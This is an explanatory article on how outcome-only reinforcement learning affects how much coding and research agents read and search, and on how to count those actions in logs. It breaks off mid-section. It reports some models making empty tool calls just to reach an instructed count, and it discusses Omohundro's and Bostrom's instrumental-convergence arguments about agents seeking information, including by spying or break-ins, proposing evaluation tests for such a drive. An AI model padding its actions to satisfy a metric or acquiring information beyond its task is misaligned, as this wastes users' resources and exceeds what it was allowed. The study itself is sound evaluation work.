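# How reinforcement-trained coding and research agents gather information, and how to judge whether they gather too much

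## Coding and research agents and how they are trained

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the results. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known examples. A research agent works similarly, but it uses a search engine or a collection of documents and produces an answer instead of a code change. Both usually start without the information they need to finish the task. A user describes a symptom or asks a question, and the agent has to find the faulty line or the relevant document.

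An information-gathering action is one that the agent takes to learn something, such as reading a file, searching, running a diagnostic command or asking the user. Each one takes time and costs money, and its result uses some of the limited text that the model can process at once. Developers now train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program scores the results. This training can change how much information an agent gathers before it acts.

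### The agent loop

The model receives a task and writes some text, which may include a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. Software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and appends the output to the text so far. The model then reads all of the text and writes again, and the loop ends when it replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is the text the model sees. One model can run in several harnesses.

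A turn is one pass through this loop, consisting of a model output and the tool results that follow it. The full record of an attempt is called a trajectory, or a rollout when the attempt takes place during training. Usage varies, so turn counts from different sources may not be comparable. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's reply, and such a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

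### One bug fix, turn by turn

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a short session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

| Turn | What the agent does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests with `npm test`; three fail | Running a diagnostic |
| 2 | Opens `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | Reading |
| 3 | Changes `auth.ts` | Editing |
| 3 | Runs `npm test` again; all three pass | Checking |
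| 4 | Tells the user that the bug is fixed | Final reply, no tool call |

`npm test` appears twice under different labels because the agent runs it before the edit to find out what is wrong and afterwards to check whether the repair worked. Rules for sorting logged commands therefore have to take into account where each command falls in the trajectory. Some actions also fit two categories. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) reproduces a run in which an agent had to make a class in the Django web framework iterable. The agent opened the relevant file, then wrote and ran a small script to see how the class currently behaved. Creating the script changed the project's files, but its purpose was diagnostic.

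The agent doesn't search in the `auth.ts` session because the user named the file. For the vaguer request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic describes a longer sequence in which the agent reads the error output and then searches for the relevant source files. The agent also doesn't ask the user anything in the `auth.ts` session. An agent can ask questions only if the harness allows it. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) adds this option to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, by giving the agent a `message_user` action. It also replaces the full report with a shorter opening query. A second language model, which has the full report, plays the user.

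How much information an agent must gather depends heavily on what the request leaves out. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes an internal benchmark of tasks taken from the company's own engineers' sessions. The median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the report considers. In one task, a user complains that a job reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. A build tool had mistranslated one keyword, which made an old error come back after a later success. To find this fault, the agent had to compare the source code with production logs, which also contained misleading, unrelated warnings.

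### A question that needs several sources

Suppose a research agent is asked which is older, the university where Alan Turing took his doctorate or the one where Claude Shannon took his. It searches for Turing's education, reads a result and finds Princeton. A second search leads to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agent can then look up the two founding dates, 1746 and 1861, which it couldn't do earlier because those queries depend on the results of the first two. It might check one of the dates on another page before it answers.

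At each step the agent chooses whether to search, how to word the query and what to do with the results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies these choices as the points where reinforcement learning can intervene. A search can be unnecessary, since a large model may well already know all four facts in the example. Coding agents can also rely on memory instead of looking things up, at least on public projects. As Cursor notes, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after it found that leading models could reproduce reference fixes from memory.

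### Learning from examples

Training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories. At each position in an example, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). The trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable, which reduces a quantity called the loss.

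In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 command-line trajectories from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The usual form of fine-tuning raised the share of tasks that the larger model, Qwen3-8B, solved on a single attempt from 2.7% to 9.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 12.3%.

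A model trained to imitate a teacher picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills. If the teacher opened six files before each edit, the student will tend to do the same, whether or not the fifth and sixth helped. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a comparison should therefore use the fine-tuned checkpoint as its baseline, which is the saved copy of the model from which reinforcement learning began. A comparison with the original model would also include the effect of imitation.

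### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but no examples to copy. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for coding. Each task has a problem statement, a repository in its starting state and a verifier program that runs tests. The agent works without seeing the tests until it stops or reaches a limit. The verifier then assigns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. This is an outcome-only reward because it depends on the final state of the code, not on which files the agent read or how many commands it ran.

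The model makes several attempts at the same task, eight in the runs by Du and colleagues. Because it samples its words with some randomness, the attempts differ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The subscript i identifies one attempt in a group of G attempts at the same task. r_i is the reward for that attempt, and r stands for all the rewards in the group, r_1 to r_G. mean(r) is their average, and std(r) is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. A_i is the advantage of attempt i, the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a great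 deal of memory, as Lin and colleagues explain.

The trainer then raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage, with a cap on how much one update can change these probabilities. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which every token the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage. The command that found the bug therefore gets the same credit or blame as a pointless search two turns earlier, depending on whether the attempt succeeds.

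When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. In one training run by Du and colleagues, the share of groups in which all eight attempts passed or all eight failed rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last. They had tried to limit this problem by selecting tasks that another model solved one to three times in four tries. A comparison run on unselected tasks ended with the same score it started with. Under such a reward, an agent learns about gathering information only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

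Some developers change the formula. Cursor, for example, does not divide by the standard deviation. Its reward includes smaller terms besides correctness, such as a penalty that grows with the number of tool calls and turns. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, only those terms differ, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it would turn trivial differences in behaviour into large advantages.

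### What the agent reads and what it learns to write

A trajectory contains both text the model wrote and text returned by tools. Both enter the context and influence later actions. The trainer normally masks the tool results from the loss, which means leaving those tokens out when calculating how to change the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that without the mask, the model would learn to predict retrieved text that it did not choose. Reinforcement therefore acts on the decision to search and the wording of the query, while the returned page affects training only through what the agent does next.

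Two groups have tried removing part of the mask. Shrivastava and colleagues kept GRPO for the model's own tokens and added a second, lightly weighted loss for predicting the terminal's output. Qwen3-8B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 5.17% with this method, compared with 2.70% with GRPO alone. When prediction was weighted too heavily, however, some runs collapsed into useless commands whose predictable output gave the agent little information. Zhang and colleagues removed the mask only during supervised fine-tuning, then applied ordinary GRPO. Their 8B model did slightly worse on single attempts than the conventionally trained one (11.0% against 12.3%), but it solved more tasks when given sixteen attempts at each (27.0% against 23.6%) and kept using a wider range of commands. Agents trained with the same reward can therefore explore differently depending on how the mask is applied.

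### Limits that shape the behaviour

Reinforcement learning fits a model to its training conditions, including the number of turns, the size of the context and the available tools. For example, Anthropic points out that a limit of two turns would have stopped the `auth.ts` session before the edit. If a developer trained a model under that limit with a reward for passing tests, every attempt that ran the tests and then opened the files would score zero. Only attempts that edited sooner could earn a reward, so training would favour guessing.

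Actual limits are looser but vary widely. Shrivastava and colleagues allowed 16 turns and about 16,000 tokens of context. Du and colleagues allowed 200,000 tokens, and 200 turns in evaluation. Everything the agent reads counts towards the context limit, so opening one long file can use up much of the smaller budget but little of the larger one.

How trainers treat an attempt that hits the limit also matters. Du and colleagues keep its score, so an agent that reads until its budget runs out usually gets a zero and learns from it. Other trainers discard overlong attempts, which removes that pressure. Cursor keeps them and cites earlier work in which discarding them made outputs grow too quickly. A harness can also compress earlier text into a summary when the context fills up. Cursor trains its model to write these summaries and applies the final reward to them too, so a summary that drops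 a crucial finding tends to get a lower reward.

The choice of tools affects both how an agent behaves and how its behaviour is recorded. Claude Code has a dedicated search tool, while the agents Du and colleagues trained used shell commands to search in the OpenHands harness. Before Du and colleagues trained it, their model solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, 62.4% in Claude Code and 57.2% in a third harness, OpenCode. Skill gained in one harness may not carry over to another. Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a model that another team had further trained for coding. In Claude Code it scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the model it was trained from, but in OpenHands it scored 0.4 points lower.

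Even the wording of the instructions can affect how many actions an agent takes. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that telling Claude models to "make 50+ tool calls" usefully shifted them from reasoning towards testing their ideas. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached 50.

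### Two questions about a trained agent

Assessing how such an agent gathers information involves measuring how much the gathering changes with training and judging how much of it the task needed. Measuring the change requires comparing checkpoints on the same tasks, in the same harness and under the same limits, because a difference in any of these can alter the amount of gathering even if the model hasn't changed. To judge how much gathering was necessary, an evaluator also needs evidence about the task itself.

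*CodeGrep* (2026) examines a Django bug that shows why counting an agent's actions cannot establish whether they were needed. Working alone, an agent took 74 actions and failed. Six of its first nine actions were searches for "oauth2", the name of a third-party package that happened to appear in the bug report. When a separate retrieval model supplied hints about where to look, the same agent went straight to the file `related.py`, ran one search and fixed the bug in 15 actions. Anyone can tell from the totals that the first run was much longer, but only someone who knows where the bug was can tell that the "oauth2" searches were wasted.

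## Why a reward for the final result can teach an agent to look first

In the Django example, opening `related.py` was very useful to the agent, and the searches for "oauth2" were useless. Decision theory measures this usefulness as the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the result from learning something before acting, minus the effort of learning it. An outcome-only reward counts the improvement but not the effort, so it can teach an agent to look before it acts without teaching it when to stop looking.

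### The value of a look

Suppose a coding agent has a bug report and a plausible guess about the cause. If it edits the code at once, the tests pass with probability 0.70. If it first opens the file named in the error message, the probability rises to 0.90, because the file sometimes shows that the guess was wrong. Opening a second file raises it to 0.91. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, these probabilities are also the expected rewards.

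| Looks before editing | Expected reward if looks are free | Expected reward if each look costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.91 | 0.81 |

If there is no penalty for looking, both looks are worth taking. With a penalty of 0.05 per look, only the first is, because the second adds just 0.01. If the penalty is above 0.20, the agent does best to edit straight away.

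*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced AI, formally defines the value of information, before costs, as the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. This value can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the information would never change a decision. For example, opening the second file has no value, however relevant it looks, if the agent would make the same edit whatever the file contained.

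Looking first can lower a language model's chance of success even when looking carries no penalty, because language models are not ideal decision-makers. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAAS* that extra searches can bring in noisy evidence that distracts a research agent from the right answer. An evaluator has to measure the effect of a look by running the agent with and without it. About 60 attempts in each condition will usually distinguish a success rate of 0.70 from 0.90, but distinguishing 0.90 from 0.91 takes more than 13,000 in each (for a 5% significance level and 80% power).

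### One group of eight attempts

A trainer doesn't know these probabilities either and has to learn from sampled attempts. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent tries to fix the bug eight times. In five attempts it opens the file before editing, and four of those pass. In the other three it edits without opening the file first, and one passes.

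Five of the eight rewards are 1, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. The two possible advantages are:

success: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = 0.775

failure: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.291

This calculation divides by the full group size, eight, when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead gives 0.725 and −1.208, which changes the scale but not the comparison.

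| First move | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file | 4 | 1 | (4 × 0.775 − 1.291) / 5 = 0.36 |
| Edits at once | 1 | 2 | (0.775 − 2 × 1.291) / 3 = −0.60 |

The update makes opening the file more likely and editing at once less likely, although nobody wrote a reward for reading files. One such group is weak evidence that looking helps. If looking made no difference and five attempts passed, there would still be a 29% chance that at least four of the passes fell among the five attempts that looked. Training works because chance differences tend to cancel over many groups while real ones add up. When a look adds only 0.01, other pressures can easily outweigh that difference.

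Suppose that one of the successful attempts also opened the project's licence file, which has nothing to do with the bug. The command that opened it receives an advantage of 0.775, the same as the command that found the fault. Over many groups this credit may cancel out, because useless reads also occur in failed attempts, where they receive −1.291. It doesn't cancel out when the useless action regularly accompanies a useful one. If all five attempts that opened the faulty file had opened the licence file first, opening the licence file would also have an average advantage of 0.36. Unless the trainer gives credit to single steps, it can't separate the two actions until some attempts contain one without the other. Research agents can learn wasteful habits under such a reward, and Tang and colleagues saw the share of redundant searches rise during training.

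### When every attempt succeeds

If the agent improves until all eight attempts pass, the formula divides zero by zero. Du and colleagues add 0.000001 to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero. Other trainers skip the group, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning, samples extra tasks and discards those on which the attempts all succeed or all fail, so that each batch contains only groups with mixed results.

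One of the eight successful attempts may have read four files and another forty. Both receive zero advantage, so an outcome-only reward does not favour the shorter attempt. The same is true in a group where some attempts fail, because these two would receive the same positive advantage. The reward therefore does not discourage a habit that wastes time but never causes a failure. A penalty on actions, such as the one Cursor applies to tool calls, would discourage it.

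A single failure can have a large effect. If seven of the eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 0.378 and the failure has −2.646, about twice the size of a failure's advantage in the earlier group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. If the failed attempt was also the only one that skipped a look, the update pushes strongly towards looking, without counting the time and tokens used by the seven looks. An agent trained this way could learn to read a great deal to guard against rare failures.

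### How the loss can change length

Attempts can still get longer or shorter under an outcome-only reward because of how the trainer combines tokens from attempts of different lengths. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each attempt and then over attempts, so each token's weight is its attempt's advantage divided by the attempt's length.

| Attempt | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens | Weight per token at 4,000 tokens |
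|---|---|---|
| Success (0.775) | 0.00078 | 0.00019 |
| Failure (−1.291) | −0.00129 | −0.00032 |

Dividing by length favours brevity among successes, because a short attempt gets a stronger push per token, and length among failures, because a long attempt gets a weaker penalty per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this bias accounts for some of the growth in response length that other researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. When they removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer. They also found the division by length in several popular implementations of proximal policy optimization, although that method's formula doesn't contain it. Finding out whether a training run had this bias therefore requires checking the code as well as the name of the algorithm.

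*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, under GRPO's averaging, a small Qwen3 model's incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones, which fits this account. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the loss was responsible, since hard problems can produce both longer attempts and more errors.

Whether attempts get longer or shorter depends on the balance between successes and failures. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, conclude that high accuracy pushes length down and low accuracy pushes it up. They trained the same vision-language model twice, changing only the loss function. Its responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, a variant that limits updates by whole attempts instead of single tokens. In practice, GSPO's limits discard more failed attempts than successful ones, so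 the preference for short successes has the larger effect. This matters for coding agents because Du and colleagues used GSPO in their main experiments.

The training tasks also affected response length. Under GSPO, the same model's responses shrank on one dataset but grew when the researchers added a second set of harder mathematics problems. Longer attempts can therefore come from the loss function or from tasks that reward longer work. To separate the two, Liu, Yin and colleagues multiply each attempt's loss by its length, which cancels the bias. *DAPO* instead gives every token in the group equal weight, so tokens in a long failed attempt are no longer penalized less than tokens in a short one.

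All these experiments used mathematics or visual reasoning problems, in which the model writes one continuous response. An agent's trajectory also contains tool results, which Du and colleagues leave out when they measure length for the loss. A command that opens a 3,000-line file may be only twenty tokens long. The length effect should therefore change how many commands an agent issues and how much it reasons between them, but have little direct effect on how much text each command returns. An agent trained to write less might even open whole files instead of writing several narrower queries.

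### How a budget sets a price

When an agent has a hard limit on turns, an extra look can lower its expected reward even if the reward depends only on the tests. Suppose the second look in the bug example also adds a 2% risk that the agent runs out of turns before it finishes. The expected reward after two looks falls from 0.91 to 0.91 × 0.98 ≈ 0.892, which is less than the 0.90 expected after one, so the agent does better to stop after the first look.

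*DAPO* compares several ways of treating attempts that exceed the length limit. By default, it penalises any response cut off at the limit, which can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving cut-off responses out of the loss removes this penalty, and doing so raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

A gradual penalty lies between these two methods. In *DAPO*, it starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally gets a reward of 1, so one that is 18,432 tokens long, halfway through the range, gets 0.5. Answers under 16,384 tokens get no length penalty, so an agent trained this way has a reason to finish in time but no reason to limit its reading on short tasks. An evaluator might therefore see excess reading on easy problems and restraint on long ones.

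### From useful looks to a general tendency

These calculations concern particular tasks. An older argument about goals in general concludes that many different agents will seek information. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) claims that the same pressures act on any system that chooses actions likely to achieve its goal, whether its designers use neural networks, theorem provers or something else. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would still seek more computing power, because that would help it win.

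Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the argument to information, which he expects such systems to acquire by trade, spying, break-ins or better sensors. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom generalises the idea in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help with nearly anything. Gathering information is a likely example, since better knowledge can help with the decisions most goals involve.

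The argument also implies that an agent that wants information only as a means has no reason to seek facts that couldn't change any of its decisions. Omohundro adds that an efficient system will divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each use contributes equally. Such a system would stop searching once the same effort could do more good elsewhere.

When looking carries no penalty, however, an agent can keep looking for a long time. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them, count them again, and keep gathering resources for further checks. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value. The unpenalised second look, worth 0.01, is a small case of the same behaviour.

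Both authors have in mind agents that work out what serves their goals. Training on many tasks might select for a similar tendency to gather information without any such planning. Suppose a developer trains one model on thousands of bugs, research questions, spreadsheets and games, and the model does better on most of them when it looks first. Repeated updates then make it more likely to look first. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, it could develop a general tendency to find things out before acting, even on tasks outside the training set.

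This proposal is plausible, but the argument from goals doesn't establish it. Although Omohundro includes neural networks in his claim, his argument relies on systems that model and improve themselves. Training could instead produce many narrow rules, such as opening the file named in an error message, which would earn the same reward on the same tasks. Outcome-only training also does little to correct a rule that is too broad, because attempts with and without a harmless but unneeded look succeed equally often. Only tasks in which needless looking causes failures would teach the agent to be selective.

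### Three readings of an increase

Suppose reinforcement learning doubles the number of files an agent reads before its first edit. The agent may have learned to look when looking helps. If so, the earlier checkpoint often acted without facts it needed, and the later one detects when such facts are missing and looks them up.

The agent may instead have learned to look by default. It might list the directory and open several files at the start of every task because that routine usually preceded success in training. A third possibility is that the agent has a general drive to acquire information. It would then seek information across different tasks and tools, including facts of no use to the current task, and give up reward to get it. "Drive" here describes only behaviour. Bostrom considers the word misleading because it suggests a felt urge.

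All three readings predict more looking on ordinary tasks, so a rising count can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ when an evaluator changes the conditions.

| Condition | Looking when it helps | Looking by default | General drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needed facts are in the prompt | Looking falls to almost nothing | The usual routine continues | The agent looks for other facts it doesn't yet have |
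| Looking is useless | The agent stops once it can tell | The usual actions continue, even with empty results | The agent turns to any source that offers something new |
| Looking is costly | The least valuable looks disappear first | Little changes until further training | Looking may fall, but the agent still pays more than the information is worth to the task |

The first condition requires facts that the agent has reason to trust. If it believes the supplied code has a one in ten chance of being out of date, a look that would catch the error can be worth up to 0.10 in expected reward. A single check of the supplied lines is therefore weak evidence about which interpretation is right, and reading unrelated files after that check is stronger evidence. The evaluator also needs to confirm that the supplied facts are sufficient, for example by testing whether the agent still succeeds with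 its search tools switched off.

For the second condition, an evaluator could specify an edit so completely that nothing in the repository could change it, or give the agent a search tool that returns only irrelevant pages. An agent can't know that a tool is useless until it has tried it, so only searches after the first few failures count as evidence. Habit and a general drive to look would both keep the agent looking. To help tell them apart, the evaluator could add a folder of unfamiliar, plainly irrelevant documents that the agent is allowed to read. An agent following a routine would probably ignore the folder, whereas one with a general drive would tend to open it.

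In the third condition, the agent has to be told the penalty for looking. The evaluator can tell it that each look deducts 0.05 from its score, then repeat the test with several different penalties. In the bug example, an agent that looks when it helps would take two looks without a penalty, one at 0.05 and none above 0.20. An agent that takes two looks at every penalty is probably following a routine, but it may simply have failed to take the stated penalty into account. As a control, the evaluator can penalize something else, such as the length of the final reply, and see whether the agent responds to that.

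An agent that keeps notes between sessions complicates all three tests. Facts that don't help with today's bug may help with next week's, so reading beyond the task could be sensible. The evaluator should therefore switch the memory off and tell the agent that no later task will follow. If the agent still spends effort on irrelevant facts, future usefulness is a much weaker explanation.

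## Counting information-gathering actions in agent logs

All three tests require the evaluator to count information-gathering actions, but an agent's log records tool calls. One call can list a directory, search it and open a file, and the same command can read a file in one turn and overwrite one in the next. The evaluator therefore has to identify the operations in each call before counting them, using the same rules for every checkpoint.

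### Turning tool calls into operations

Counting starts with matching each call to its output. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, did this for 143,209 trajectories from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. Their program uses fixed rules to assign each call to one of ten operations, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. Fixed rules give the same count every time. Du and colleagues also used a deterministic scan instead of a judge model to measure how behaviour changed during training.

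The next step is to split compound commands. In `cd src && grep -n export *.py && cat writer.py`, a parser that used only the first word would record a change of directory and miss a search and a read. Commands joined by `&&` or `;` count as separate operations. A command after `&&` runs only if the one before it succeeded, so the parser has to check that it ran. Commands joined by a pipe count as one operation, because normally only the last command's output reaches the agent.

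Each operation then gets a label based on its effect, because the same command can read or write a file. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts 88,208 uses of `cat` in one collection of trajectories, of which 49.1% read a file and 50.9% wrote one. Similarly, `sed -n` prints lines and `sed -i` changes them.

Counting by tool name is also misleading, especially across harnesses. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 used a dedicated reading tool for 90.5% of its file reads in Claude Code but for only 5.5% in a harness similar to SWE-agent, where it mostly used shell commands. Counting only calls to the dedicated tool would make the same model appear to read far more in Claude Code than in the other harness. A harness's own records can also miss files read through the shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*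 (2026) describes a harness whose reading tool records each read but whose shell tool doesn't track which files a command touched.

The parser also has to check what each command returned. *RepoMirage* (2026) counts a file as accessed only if the agent saw some of its contents. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its tracking program, Ledger, records a read only when a command returns untruncated text from a single file, and it stores the range of lines returned. Failed reads belong in a separate count because they use up a turn but reveal little except that the path was wrong.

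Finally, an evaluator has to check the labels. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their parser's labels with the consensus of six language models on 500 calls. The two agreed on 82.4% of operations but on only 68.8% of labels for the type of file change. Constant errors mostly cancel out when an evaluator compares checkpoints, but an agent's command style can change. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the share of reads that used `sed -n` rose from 6.9% to 58.8%, so a parser that missed `sed -n` would have shown a sharp drop in reading. The evaluator should therefore check samples from both the earliest and the latest checkpoint.

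### A sample log

In this invented log, an agent investigates why exporting a table loses its last row.

| Turn | Command | Result | Tokens returned | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls src && grep -rn "export" src` | File list; matching lines in `export.py` and `cli.py` | 200 | Listing; search |
| 2 | `cat src/export.py` | Whole file | 1,900 | Read |
| 3 | `pytest tests/test_export.py` | One test fails | 700 | Diagnostic test |
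| 4 | `sed -n '40,80p' src/export.py` | Lines 40 to 80 | 450 | Repeat read, text unchanged |
| 5 | `cat > probe.py` with a short script, then `python probe.py` | Shows what the function does with an empty table | 40 | Scratch file; diagnostic run |
| 6 | `cat src/writer.py` | No such file | 20 | Failed read |
| 7 | `cat src/io/writer.py` | Whole file | 1,100 | Read |
| 8 | `sed -i 's/rows\[:-1\]/rows/' src/export.py` | No output | 0 | Edit |
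| 9 | `sed -n '40,80p' src/export.py` | The edited lines | 450 | Check: repeat read, text changed |
| 10 | `pytest tests/test_export.py && git diff` | Tests pass; the change appears | 270 | Check: test; inspection |

Turns 3 and 10 run the same test under different labels, as with `npm test` in the `auth.ts` session. Wang and colleagues distinguish reruns that follow an edit, which may provide new evidence, from reruns without an edit, which usually reproduce the old result.

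Turn 5 is harder to label, as was the diagnostic script for the Django class. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) classifies bug-reproduction scripts as tests, and Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, classify them as validation. Here, running the script counts as information gathering because it happens before the repair and the script isn't part of the fix. This choice also affects other measures. If `probe.py` counted as the first edit, the number of successful reads before the first edit would fall from three to two.

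| Measure | Value in the sample log |
|---|---|
| Operations attempted | 13 |
| Distinct files opened | 2, or 3 if matching lines from a search count |
| Successful reads | 4 |
| Repeat reads | 2, one of them of unchanged text |
| Successful reads before the first edit | 3 |
| Searches | 1, plus 1 directory listing |
| Test runs | 2, one before the edit and one after |
| Tokens returned | 5,130 |

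Counts of repeat reads should also separate changed from unchanged text, because rereading edited lines is a way of checking them. Rereading unchanged text is more likely to be waste, and it is common. Wang and colleagues counted 1,875 such rereads by GPT-5 mini and 5,840 by MiniMax M2.5 over 500 tasks, or about 4 and 12 per task. With Ledger, which reminded the agents what they had already seen and blocked some repeats, these rereads fell by 24% and 35%, and both agents solved more tasks. Many of the rereads were therefore probably unnecessary, although the reminders may have helped in other ways. A reread can still be useful if the harness has removed the earlier text from the context.

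### Why counts, shares and tokens can disagree

The four successful reads make up 31% of the operations in the sample log but returned 76% of the tokens. If the agent ran the tests ten more times after its edit, their share of operations would fall to 17%, even though the agent would have read the same text. A falling share can therefore mean that an agent is doing more of something else.

In real logs, the share of file reads can rise while the number of reads falls. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.4 made 24.4 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol made 12.8, while the share of file reads rose slightly, from 29.2% to 30.3%, so the number of reads fell by roughly half. Some of the drop in calls may come from packing more commands into each call, which is another reason to split compound commands before counting.

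A third measure is the number of tokens each action returns. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 coding trajectories from two models in two harnesses. Reading files and running commands took up 67.4% of turns but returned only 43.7% of the tokens. Edits took up 29.9% of turns and returned 51.8%, because the editing tool printed the surrounding code after each change. Measuring information gathering by total tokens returned would therefore attribute more than half of it to edits. Recording tokens separately for each kind of operation avoids this.

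Kumar and Pandey also estimated the cost of each attempt and tested what predicted it. Turn count alone accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of a tool result for 4%. Attempts with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much, since each turn sends the earlier text to the model again, mostly at a discount. Turn count and cost are partly linked by definition, because an attempt's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. The collection also left out attempts that reached the turn limit, which may include some where the agent kept reading large files until it ran out of turns.

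The 4% figure measures how well the average size of a tool result predicts cost differences between attempts, not what share of the total cost comes from results. Reading can still be expensive. Kumar and Pandey calculated that shrinking every tool result to 5% of its length, at no cost and with no loss of quality, would save 48% to 60% of the total. To work out what extra reading costs, an evaluator therefore needs the number of turns it adds, the number of tokens it returns and the number of later turns that process those tokens again.

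### Counting searches by research agents

A search engine's log may contain only a stream of queries, without marking where one task ends and another begins. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) divided such a log into sessions, using 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research agents. They trained a classifier to estimate whether two queries belong to the same task. Each new query joined the best-matching recent session from the same network address if the classifier scored the match at least 0.5 and no more than ten minutes had passed since that session's last query. Otherwise, it started a new session. The classifier matched 94% of the labels in a held-out test, but a language model had produced those labels, so the classifier could agree less often with the real task boundaries.

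The method produced 3.97 million sessions, nearly half with only one query. A language model labelled the purpose of each session in a sample of those with two to ten queries. The purpose was to find facts in 88.6% of them, to get an answer that required reasoning, such as comparison or analysis, in 7.4%, and to learn how to do something in 4.0%. The model also labelled each step from one query to the next. The examples below are invented.

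| Change of query | Example | Share of steps | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | "Turing education" to "Turing doctorate university" | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Broader | "Turing doctorate university" to "Turing education" | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Related topic | "Turing doctorate" to "Shannon doctorate" | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| Repetition | "Turing doctorate university" to "where did Turing take his doctorate" | 32.2% | 78.2% |

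Overlap is the number of documents both queries returned, divided by the number that at least one returned. Repetitions are the obvious candidates for redundant searches, but an average overlap below 100% means that at least some of them changed the results. In fact-seeking sessions, repetitions rose to 42.7% of steps by the ninth step. Sessions that found an answer quickly had ended by then and no longer counted toward the average, so the rise may not mean that agents repeat themselves more as a session goes on.

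Ning and colleagues then tested whether later queries draw on earlier results. For each new query, they took the words that weren't in the previous query and calculated how many had appeared in documents the agent had already retrieved:

term adoption rate = new words found in earlier results / all new words

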